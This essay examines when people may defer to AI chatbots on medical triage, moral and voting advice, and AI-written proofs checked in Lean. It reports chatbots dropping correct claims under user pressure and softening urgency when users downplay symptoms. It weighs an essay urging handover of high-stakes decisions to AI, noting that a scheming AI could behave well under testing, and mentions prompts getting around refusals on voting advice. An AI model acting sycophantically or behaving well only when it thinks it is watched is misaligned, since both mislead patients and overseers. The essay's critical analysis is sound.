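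Developers often test medical chatbots by having a second AI play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time. But their scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people, so a developer who relied on this test could easily miss the problem.

### Have newer systems closed the gap?

The participants used these chatbots in autumn 2024, and all three models are now old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson says ChatGPT's current models are significantly better at health questions. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who worked on the experiment replies that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

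Tests of chatbots on their own give each side some support. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 versions of ChatGPT on 45 written cases in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. The best version, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, other medical care and self-care 74% of the time, and newer versions were no better overall. But the later ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on 89% of the respiratory questions that Xiao and colleagues asked in July 2026.

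The form of the exchange still makes a large difference. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six leading models the ChatGPT Health test cases in their original exam-like form, a sixth of the answers to emergencies were not urgent enough. The share rose to half when they rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely. Their own asthma case showed the opposite effect, and this result rests on only four emergencies. Still, it makes it hard to argue that chatbots do badly only because researchers test them with exam-style questions.

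Trials with real users are more encouraging. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents in the Fitbit app. Agents that interviewed people about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis were more accurate than those that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The odds that the AI's list of possible diagnoses was right were also 2.56 times the odds for clinicians who read the same conversations. If the clinicians were right half the time, the AI would be right 72% of the time. However, the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions, and the researchers scored the lists against diagnoses that participants reported.

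Structure also helped in another large trial, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026). The researchers offered 5,960 American adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the plain chatbot's and about equally safe, and more of the agents' users felt prepared.

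At a clinic in Boston, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot before their appointments while physicians watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. In over half of cases, the chatbot's suggestions matched the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

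None of these three studies had a group without AI, so they can't show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. A Chinese trial listed by Syfrah (2025) has a more useful design. It planned to have 6,360 laypeople answer a written case unaided, look it up with either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then answer again. The trial finished in July 2025, but the listing gives no results.

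Bean and colleagues' experiment therefore remains the best direct evidence on whether chatbots help the public, even though the models it tested are two years old. Its use of made-up scenarios is another limitation, because people may talk differently about their own health, as Stanford researcher Ethan Goh told CNA. Someone who is actually wheezing can answer questions that a script doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to describe the attack well.

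### How a reliable adviser can give unreliable advice

Better interviewing would fix only part of what went wrong in the British experiment, because people named a relevant condition at most half as often as the chatbots mentioned one. Suppose better questions had raised the share of conversations that mentioned one from 69% to 95%. If people had still named one only half as often, about 47% of their answers would have been right, which is no better than the control group did without a chatbot.

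Missing facts matter even more when someone is deciding whether to seek care. Suppose a woman has a 10% chance of being in danger and will go to hospital if the chance is above 2%. She asks a chatbot that wrongly reassures 8% of people in danger, as ChatGPT-5.5 did in Xiao and colleagues' test, and correctly reassures everyone who is not in danger. If the chatbot tells her to wait, her chance of being in danger falls to 0.9%, and she can reasonably stay at home.

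Now suppose the chatbot is as good as before at judging what people tell it, but three in ten people in danger leave out the symptom that would reveal the danger, and the chatbot reassures all of them. It then reassures 36% of all people in danger. Advice to wait lowers the woman's chance of being in danger only to 3.8%, so she should still go to hospital unless she knows that she has left out nothing important.

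Most tests of medical AI skip this problem because they supply cases with the relevant facts already selected. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing whether a chatbot asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans. Ordinary chatbots may do badly on such a test, since the baseline chatbot in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) rarely began by asking users for context. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* describes research in which chatbots were wrong 80% of the time when given early, limited information, but did well once they had more complete information.

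### Does an authority have to understand anything?

Philosophers who disagree about whether a machine can be an authority partly disagree about what "authority" means, but some of their positions would change what a patient should do.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Rico Hauswald the view that AI can be an authority in a functional sense. It has information its users lack, they can't see how it produces its answers, and they defer to it, much as they do with human authorities. On this view, an authority doesn't need to have beliefs. A patient can ask whether a chatbot is more likely than he is to be right, just as he can about a doctor. But the account needs to include reliability, because people also defer to quacks.

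Ferrario, Facchini and Termine disagree, arguing in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack. But they allow that a person who uses a system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. I think this is the most useful idea in the debate for medicine, because it directs attention to the person and the chatbot together, the combination that failed in the British experiment. A doctor who knows what to type and which suggestions to discard may form a hybrid worth deferring to, so on this view a patient has reason to take the chatbot's answer to such a doctor.

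Mizrahi (2025) denies that language models deserve epistemic respect, and Boisseau (2026) rejects the analogy between AI and human experts. A patient who agreed with them could still use a chatbot as he uses a thermometer, relying on it as far as tests have shown it to be accurate. Treating it as an instrument may not reduce its authority much, since most people believe a thermometer reading of 40°C even when they feel fine. Majszak and Sartori, replying to Boisseau, argue that AI may be a new kind of case that can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

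Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medical AI can't be an authority in medicine and should remain a tool that doctors use. Building on Popowicz's work, they say that medicine's authority comes from its scientific method, which looks for causes that evidence can establish, whereas medical AI finds statistical patterns.

How much this matters depends on what the patient asks. If the man with asthma asks whether he is in danger tonight, he needs only an accurate prediction, and a pattern that has held in thousands of similar attacks is enough. If he asks whether steroids would help, he needs to know what difference they would make, as a bail judge needs to know what difference bail would make. The objection is much stronger for advice about treatment. It also applies more to a system trained on scans than to a chatbot, because the chatbot has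 learned from medical writing that includes the results of drug trials.

A Virginia Tech thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), suggests treating AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they intend to communicate anything. A patient can then use some of what philosophers know about choosing between human advisers, though much of it doesn't carry over to chatbots.

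### The usual signs of an authority

Under Raz's knowability condition, patients need some way to tell whether a chatbot deserves deference. In 2001 Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence laypeople can use to choose between experts: their credentials, whether other experts agree with them, their track record, their arguments and any bias.

A passing score on a medical licensing exam is much weaker evidence of authority in a chatbot than in a doctor. Doctors have also spent years treating patients under supervision and have usually learned how to question them, and a regulator can take their licence away. Bean and colleagues tested their models on medical licensing questions about the same conditions as in their scenarios. In several cases a model scored over 80%, well above the usual pass mark of about 60%, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for the matching scenario answered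 correctly.

Even a credential that reflects real expertise covers a whole field. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* argues that this breadth makes it harder for laypeople to recognise an authority on a particular question.

It is easy to find a second chatbot that agrees with the first, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Asking the same chatbot again in a new conversation is still worthwhile, because if the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. The person advised to lie in a dark room had no way of knowing that someone else had received the opposite advice.

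Personal experience is of limited help in judging a chatbot's medical advice. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, note that people learn how far to trust a coffee machine or a washing machine by seeing how often it works. Most people don't have enough medical emergencies to learn about a chatbot this way.

Suppose one in 50 of someone's health questions concerns an emergency. A chatbot that misses half of emergencies has about a 60% chance of getting through 50 questions without missing any, and one that misses one in 20 has a 95% chance. A user who starts out 50% confident that they have the better chatbot should be only 61% confident after 50 questions without a missed emergency.

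Before chatbots, people who looked up symptoms online often still treated their doctor as the main authority. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* attributes this partly to the fragmented and inconsistent information online. A chatbot combines such information into one coherent answer, so its users lose a reminder to be careful.

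### Reasoning on display

Goldman's list also includes the arguments an expert gives, and chatbots offer many. Many chatbots now generate a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. These steps make the answers more accurate but don't always reflect how the model reached them. Users often see only a summary of the steps, or a label such as "evaluating".

Lack and colleagues argue that this display encourages deference in two stages. First, text that looks like reasoning makes a chatbot seem able to think, and so able to make a judgement in the user's place. Then the belief that AI is more objective or intelligent than people makes it seem worth deferring to. They didn't test this on users, but they cite research in which explanations increased trust even when the explanations' content was random. One participant in Bean and colleagues' experiment explained a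 decision by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

Their remedy is to discourage people from asking chatbots for reasons at all, which I think goes too far. According to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, ChatGPT Health's explanation in one asthma case identified early signs of respiratory failure, yet it advised waiting. A patient who would have stayed at home on the advice alone could have noticed from the explanation that the advice didn't fit.

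So a chatbot's reasons can be useful as a list of claims to check, even if they are poor evidence that it has thought carefully. But few people check them. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source.

### Advisers that give way

Bias is the last item on Goldman's list. A chatbot earns no fees from patients, but it may be biased towards agreeing with them. Alnasser and colleagues cite research that traces this tendency partly to training on human ratings, because people often prefer agreeable answers.

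Alnasser and colleagues put 210 questions to 14 models, then challenged each answer with scripted user objections such as "That's baseless." The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in under 2%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The researchers didn't score whether the original answers were right, so some of the dropped claims may have been wrong.

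The models' apologies were a poor guide to whether they had changed their position. They apologised in a third of replies, and kept the original claim in 59% of those. When the user had asked for health advice, 57% of replies to a challenge referred them to an outside authority, often a doctor. That is safe advice, but if a chatbot gives it whenever someone objects, the user learns little from it about whether they are ill.

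An adviser that changes its advice under pressure provides weaker evidence. Suppose a chatbot tells 90% of people in danger and 10% of people who are safe to go to hospital. A man who thinks he has a 50% chance of being in danger should lower his estimate to 10% if the chatbot tells him to wait.

Now suppose he objects that it is surely nothing whenever the chatbot tells him to go, and the chatbot then changes its answer to "wait" 40% of the time, whether or not he is in danger. It would end up telling 46% of people in danger to wait, and 94% of people who are safe. Being told to wait should then lower his estimate of the chance that he is in danger only to 33%. If the chatbot always did this, its final answer would give him no information about whether he is in danger.

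If the chatbot still advises him to go to hospital after he objects, that advice is just as strong as before and should raise his estimate to 90%. His pressure can only push the chatbot towards the answer he wants to hear, so it weakens only that answer as evidence.

A good adviser should change its answer when a patient supplies a relevant fact, such as that his breathing returned to normal an hour ago. Insistence alone, or a patient's opinion of his own symptoms, is not a good enough reason. TechTarget reports that ChatGPT Health tended to give less urgent advice to users who played their symptoms down. Patients can reduce this risk by describing their symptoms before saying what they think is wrong, and by starting a new conversation if they have already argued with the chatbot.

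### What a patient can defer on now

The accuracy figures give no reason to trust a chatbot more on whether to seek care than on what is wrong. When tested alone, the models in the British experiment named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right level of care only 56% of the time. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since a model had many ways to name a relevant condition and only one way to choose the right level of care.

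The more useful distinction is between advice to go to hospital and advice to wait. Someone who regards a missed emergency as 50 times as bad as a needless trip should follow advice to go even if it is wrong nine times in ten. For Bethany Crystal, the woman with spots on her legs, even a modest chance that ChatGPT was right justified going. Chatbots could overwhelm emergency departments by sending too many people, but Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbot users judged cases to be more urgent than the control group did.

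Advice to wait has to be much more reliable. A patient can reasonably follow it if danger was unlikely to begin with, he has described everything unusual and answered the chatbot's questions, and he hasn't pushed for that advice. He should also look out for Lange's signs that deference is unsafe, such as evidence of recurring errors on cases like his. The man with asthma should go to hospital because four uses of his inhaler haven't helped and ChatGPT Health repeatedly underestimated the danger in this kind of case.

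A patient has less need to defer to a chatbot on diagnosis. He can take its suggestions to an appointment as possibilities to discuss with a doctor, who can examine him and order tests. This is a good use of a list that often includes the right answer among several wrong ones. He shouldn't start or stop a treatment based on the list alone, because the decision also depends on what the treatment would do for him and which side effects he is willing to accept.

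These limits shift when help is far away. According to OpenAI figures reported by Medical Economics, about seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour's drive from a hospital. Someone who would have to drive for hours at night with a sick child might count a missed emergency as only ten times as bad as a needless trip. The trip would then be worthwhile only if the chance of an emergency were above about 9%. The advice to wait that left a 3.8% chance of an emergency would be good enough to follow, provided the symptoms didn't get worse.

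## Moral advice and voting advice: decisions people may need to make themselves

Even a chatbot that is accurate about medicine can't determine how much a parent should mind an unnecessary night drive to hospital. People also ask chatbots questions that depend mostly on value judgements, such as whether they may break a promise or which party to vote for. They can have good reasons not to defer on these questions, even to an adviser whose answers are usually better than their own.

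### Facts, values and duties in one decision

Suppose Maria, who is 74, has advanced cancer and must decide whether to have chemotherapy. An AI system predicts that she would live 12 comfortable months without it, or 18 months with it, 10 of which she would spend severely sick. Maria had guessed that treatment would give her several more years.

How long she would live is a question of fact. If researchers have tested the system on patients like her, and she has given it all the important information, she has no good reason to prefer her own guess and should adopt its prediction.

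Whether the extra months are worth the sickness depends on Maria's values. Suppose a sick month is worth q comfortable months to her. Chemotherapy gives her 8 comfortable months and 10 sick ones, worth 8 + 10q, and refusing it gives her 12 comfortable months, so she should have it only if q is above 0.4. If most patients put q at 0.6, treatment is worth 14 to them, and a system that recommends what suits most patients would recommend it to her. But if Maria puts q at 0.2, treatment is worth only 10 to her, and deferring would leave her worse off by the equivalent of two comfortable months, even if the system predicted her survival exactly.

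The system may know something relevant to q that she doesn't. If most patients who dreaded the sickness later found it bearable, that is evidence about what those months would be like, and she should take it seriously. But she still has to decide how much comfort matters to her compared with time.

Maria also looks after her husband, who has dementia. Treatment would leave her too ill to care for him for 10 months, while refusing it would leave him without her six months sooner. She can more easily be wrong about what she owes him than about how much she minds nausea, so a better judge of duties could in principle correct her.

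### Advice that people rate above an ethicist's

Some evidence suggests that people already see chatbots as good judges of moral questions. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In another experiment, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements slightly higher than those written by other people.

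The raters had no answer key, so these ratings measure only whether the advice seemed correct to them. If researchers had run the same experiment in 1800 and asked whether a man may own slaves, raters in many places would have given low scores to the correct advice, that he may not.

Readers may also favor answers that are better written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this argument about a similar experiment, in which people compared ten answers from ChatGPT-4 with ten from university undergraduates. Appiah writes better than most undergraduates, so style may explain less of the result in his case. Speaking to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such findings because the dilemmas are so difficult.

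The study shows that many people would be willing to take a chatbot's moral advice, but whether they should defer to it is a separate question.

### The argument over moral deference

The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2009 that acting well requires understanding why an act is right. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat, but a trustworthy friend tells her that it is wrong, and she believes the friend without thinking further about it. She may know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out whether the same reasons apply to fish. If she gives up meat only on her friend's word, she does the right thing without responding to the reasons that make it right, and Hills thinks her action has less moral worth.

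Understanding has practical value too. If a chatbot tells Maria that she owes it to her husband to refuse treatment, and she doesn't know why, she won't know whether the duty still holds if his sister offers to take him in. Hills objects to accepting a verdict without seeking the reasons for it, but not to advice that helps Maria see those reasons for herself.

Sarah McGrath raised a different problem in 2011. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but people have no independent way to check a supposed moral expert. Maria can compare the expert's verdicts only with her own moral judgements, or with those of other people who face the same difficulty. When she and the expert disagree, she can't tell from the comparison who is mistaken. An adviser who shares her errors will seem more reliable than one who could correct them, just as in the imagined experiment of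 1800.

Maria can still check whether an adviser knows the relevant facts, contradicts itself, or changes its verdict when someone alters an irrelevant detail such as a name. These checks would expose many bad advisers, but a well-informed and consistent defender of a terrible view could pass them all.

David Enoch defended moral deference in 2014 by pointing to the people who may be wronged when someone refuses to defer. Suppose a manager must decide in 100 cases whether dismissing an employee would be unjust. She judges 80 cases correctly, and she has good reason to believe that a colleague would judge 90 correctly. If she insists on her own judgement, she should expect to get ten more cases wrong than if she deferred to the colleague, and some of those mistakes will be unjust dismissals. The people dismissed gain nothing from her having acted on reasons she understood. A person who cares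 about treating others justly should want to lower the risk of wronging them, even if that makes her own action less admirable.

Enoch's reply to Hills is convincing in cases like this, where other people bear the risk. It is less convincing against McGrath, because the manager first needs grounds for thinking that her colleague judges better. She can sometimes have such grounds without an independent way to check whose moral judgements are correct. If she is furious with an employee, or would get a bonus for dismissing him, she has reason to doubt that her own judgement is reliable and should prefer the judgement of someone with nothing at stake.

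A chatbot has no money at stake in a quarrel, but it usually gets only one side's account. If a manager describes an employee as lazy and leaves out his illness, the chatbot's verdict will reflect her bias. She would do better to ask it what the employee might say in reply, and then ask him.

### Chatbots as voting advisers

Choosing a party also mixes facts, values and duties to others, but it is easier to test which party's programme is closest to a voter's stated views, because that is largely a factual question.

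Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested whether chatbots could advise people on how to vote. Researchers used statements from two established voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build profiles that each fitted a particular party, then asked four chatbots for the three best parties for each profile (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

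The chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's right-wing PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). If the profiles covered all 15 parties that had won seats in 2023, an accurate adviser would have put those two first only about 13% of the time. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect because one party on each side drew most of the nearby profiles. The chatbots hardly ever chose the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

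The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged companies to stop their systems from giving it. Monique Verdier, its vice-president, said that chatbots could lead people to a party that doesn't suit them best without their knowing it. The authority also objected that nobody can trace why a chatbot gives a particular answer, whereas outsiders can inspect how the voting aids work.

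*Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Berlin civil-liberties group Liberties, found similar problems in the Hungarian election. When researchers entered the exact positions of the governing party, Fidesz, Gemini identified it in all ten runs and ChatGPT in five. When they entered those of Tisza, the main opposition party, Gemini identified it once and ChatGPT never did. Both chatbots also discussed parties that weren't standing, which suggests they were relying on old information. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* adds that the chatbots often said they couldn't tell people how to vote and then ranked the parties anyway. Tisza still won the election with a two-thirds majority.

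*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models with 36,300 invented profiles of Japanese voters. When a profile included opposition to amending the constitution, the chance that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, although other parties took the same position. The paper attributes this to the sources the models could read. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are open to AI systems, while many large news organisations block them, and the models often mistook the party's newspaper for independent journalism. A voter who knew this would have a reason to discount the recommendation, but would not find it in an ordinary answer.

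These tests used profiles constructed by researchers, and real voters also make mistakes. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found that most survey respondents would choose a party closer to their policy views if they followed a language model's advice. People with little formal education or interest in politics would gain most. This is the best evidence for deferring to a chatbot about which party matches a voter's views. But the model recommended Germany's far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard method that compares voters and parties on the issues each voter cares about. It almost never recommended two other parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Its advice could therefore help the average voter but almost always fail a voter whose views fit Die Linke.

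Chatbots also vary in accuracy on simpler facts, such as registration deadlines. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of US voting information, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Voters can check a date with their election office in a minute, so they have little need to defer to a chatbot on it.

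### When the voter supplies no values

The results look very different when a chatbot has to supply the values itself. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterm elections. Researchers told two models to name one candidate in each race, without saying what the voter cared about. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, and the two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

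The researchers used the models through an interface for software developers. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same direct question, though Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said simple prompts could get around the refusal.

Whether a chatbot refuses to say how to vote depends on the company, the country and the date. In a January 2026 test in Spain, described in UOC's *Can AI decide how I vote?*, ChatGPT recommended a party in 43% of answers and Grok in 36%, while three other assistants refused more than 90% of the time. In the United States that autumn, Princeton researchers put voting questions to ChatGPT through real users' accounts. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the midterms. About a week after the midterms, when the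 researchers asked whom people should have voted for, it named one in 34 of 616.

### What the independence condition rules out

Better data could fix many of these errors. But even if a future system matched every voter to the right party and judged better than most people which policies were just, Raz's independence condition would still limit its authority wherever deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly.

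The condition clearly applies to Maria's choice between comfort and time, because it is her life and the correct answer depends almost entirely on what she cares about on reflection. It applies less strongly to what she owes her husband, because he would be harmed by her mistakes. It also applies only weakly to trivial choices, such as picking a restaurant, where someone loses little by letting an app decide.

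Voting is a harder case because the results mostly affect other people. Enoch's argument seems to imply that a poor judge of policy should defer to a better one for her fellow citizens' sake. But elections are more than a way to find the best policy. They also let people who disagree about values settle on equal terms whose views will prevail, and each voter contributes by registering her own judgement. If millions of voters adopted one model's judgement, the result would mostly reflect how many people had consulted it. One voter who defers does little damage to this process, so the objection applies mainly to widespread deference.

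Voting differs from some other high-stakes decisions because citizens have a claim to decide for themselves how to vote. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist quoted by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, says people should never delegate such high-stakes decisions to anyone, let alone a machine. But high stakes can't be the reason, because passengers on a collision course have their lives at stake and should want their pilot to follow the machine.

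That claim rules out replacing a voter's judgement, but it still allows many kinds of advice. A voter can ask what a technical term means, where a party stands on climate change, or what the best argument against her own view is. Wahl.Chat, a chatbot built for Germany's 2025 election, draws on party manifestos and tells users when a party hasn't addressed a point. The voter can even defer to the system on such facts, as Maria can on her survival, if it has a good record on them.

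Advice can still make part of a person's decision for them through what it mentions. Parikh found that ChatGPT more often searched for candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok focused more on immigration, taxes and crime. A voter who asks either one for "the main differences" between candidates gets a list that reflects a view about which issues matter. She can reduce this influence by first naming the issues she cares about.

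A voter who follows her trade union's recommendation is a harder case. She is deferring, yet few people would say she has given up her independence. She has judged that the union wants roughly what she wants, its aims are public, and its members can replace its leaders. She could in principle choose an AI adviser in the same way, if its values were equally stable and open to inspection. The Japanese and American results suggest that voters can't yet do this with ordinary chatbots.

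### The case for handing over high-stakes decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems should one day make most high-stakes decisions. It argues that these systems should reason about ethics and revise their values rather than preserve whatever people believe now.

The argument starts with past societies, nearly all of which did things that people now find appalling, so ours is probably making grave moral mistakes too. AI systems could become wiser, faster and more conscientious than any human leader. Their advice alone wouldn't be enough, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they dislike. Many who decide that eating meat is wrong go on eating it. A human veto wouldn't help much either if the AI is usually right when the two disagree. Bentham's Bulldog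 compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess moves of former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

The essay also responds to the worry that people would lose their say in decisions. Voters already let elected representatives decide for them, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. Future digital minds might vastly outnumber humans, and an all-human electorate might ignore their interests. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of space.

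The comparison with representatives is weaker than it looks, because voters can dismiss them at the next election. The cancer example concerns a factual question, which treatments are promising, but citizens also expect a say in questions of value, such as how much to spend on cancer instead of schools. Still, Enoch's point strengthens the essay's argument. If humans would wrong billions of beings by keeping control, their wish to decide for themselves is a poor reason to keep it.

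Bentham's Bulldog would hand over decisions only to systems that met six conditions. The table lists evidence that people might gather for each condition and how that evidence could mislead them.

| Condition | Possible evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: no hidden schemes | Good behaviour when the AI could misbehave; study of its inner workings | A scheming AI that suspected a test would also behave well |
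| Philosophical aptitude | Philosophers' ratings; benchmarks | Raters may mark down a true view that is unfamiliar |
| No lock-in: willingness to revise its values | Responses to new arguments | It may respond differently once it has power |
| Coherence: stable preferences | Similar answers over time | Bad values can be stable |
| Intelligence | Success on hard problems | Skill at reaching goals doesn't show that the goals are good |
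| Testing on smaller decisions | A record of, say, running a company well | Business success reveals little about justice |

McGrath's problem affects philosophical aptitude most. Carlsen's record shows that he is better at chess than a beginner because both accept checkmate as the test, but ethics has no such agreed test. Bentham's Bulldog expects an AI's most valuable corrections to be the ones people resist most, and people can't test those corrections against their own views. An AI that had discovered a moral truth could look the same to them as one that had gone badly wrong.

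The essay suggests asking the AI whether its values are objectively right, once people have some assurance of its aptitude. But they would still need a way to get that assurance. Bentham's Bulldog says that within 500 years people will either know whether they have solved the alignment problem or be dead. But people need to know before they decide whether to hand over control, and an AI could make terrible moral mistakes without killing everyone.

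Suppose that handing control to a good AI is worth 100, handing it to a bad one is worth -100, and keeping it is worth 0. If people are 70% sure that the AI is good, handing over control has an expected value of 40 (70 minus 30). A test that identified bad systems perfectly would raise the expected value to 70, because people would hand control only to a good AI. If good and bad systems both passed the test, the expected value would stay at 40. Larger stakes multiply all these values, so they make a reliable test more valuable, but they don't make it easier to find one.

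Partial tests may be possible. Researchers could train a model only on writing from before 1800 and see whether it reasoned its way to rejecting slavery. They would be judging it by their own moral views, but on a question where they have excellent reason to be confident. Success would still be weaker evidence of the model's reliability on questions that divide people today.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that humans make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI for a period before handing them over, and that an early handover ideally be reversible, with a legal process for taking back control. That process would protect people against mistakes they could recognise, but they would see no reason to use it if the AI's arguments had persuaded them that a mistake was right.

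## AI research: proofs that can be checked and safety judgements that cannot

People have no agreed test for whether an AI's moral conclusions are right, but mathematicians have one for its proofs. A computer program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. AI companies also use their systems for safety research, but no program can check whether a lab has chosen the right line of research. A lab that takes an AI's advice on that choice has to trust both the AI's judgement and its aims.

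### What a proof checker verifies

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four known forces. Proving that it exists means showing that its equations define a consistent mathematical object without approximations. Existence is half of a Millennium Prize Problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", is still open.

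Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the model's written argument runs to 1,147 pages. The five outside physicists who reviewed the result said they did not claim to fully understand it. On 10 November they accepted it anyway, because OpenAI had also given them about a million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

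A Lean proof begins with definitions and a statement of the theorem that uses them. The steps that follow are so small that each can be derived from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. A part of Lean called the kernel checks every step. The proof either compiles or it doesn't, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains in a report on ten earlier OpenAI results.

A reader also needs to know which axioms, or starting assumptions, the proof uses, because a proof that assumed its own conclusion would still compile. For those ten earlier results, OpenAI listed the axioms behind each main theorem and explained how to repeat the checks. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, someone checking the translation into Lean needs to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

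People have to read those statements because the kernel can't check whether a definition matches its name. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a careless definition of "prime" included every odd number, a valid one-line proof would compile without proving the conjecture, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number.

### What the committee had to judge

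Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can check whether the formal proof is valid, but that it is harder to tell whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

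The committee had relevant expertise. One member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official statement of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Another, Michael Douglas, had already translated a simpler quantum field theory into Lean. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) describes that work.

Its verdict has not ended the argument over what the theorem amounts to. Peter Woit of Columbia University points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes existence proofs that rely on compactness alone. A compactness argument shows that some of the approximations in a series must converge to a limit, but not that there is only one limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on has two, because every second term is 0 and the rest are 1. A proof that uses compactness is still allowed if it establishes enough about the limit by other means,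 but Woit thinks OpenAI's proof fails to do this. He objects to OpenAI's description of the theorem, so running the kernel again can't settle the dispute.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the written paper is right. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down, along with a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the functions than the paper does. Anders Hansen, who led that study, thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore rely on the result, but should check any technique she borrows from the paper.

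Errors in written AI proofs are common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI reviewer, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all eleven mistakes. Experts confirmed them, though the papers' main conclusions survived revision. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a proof, GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof.

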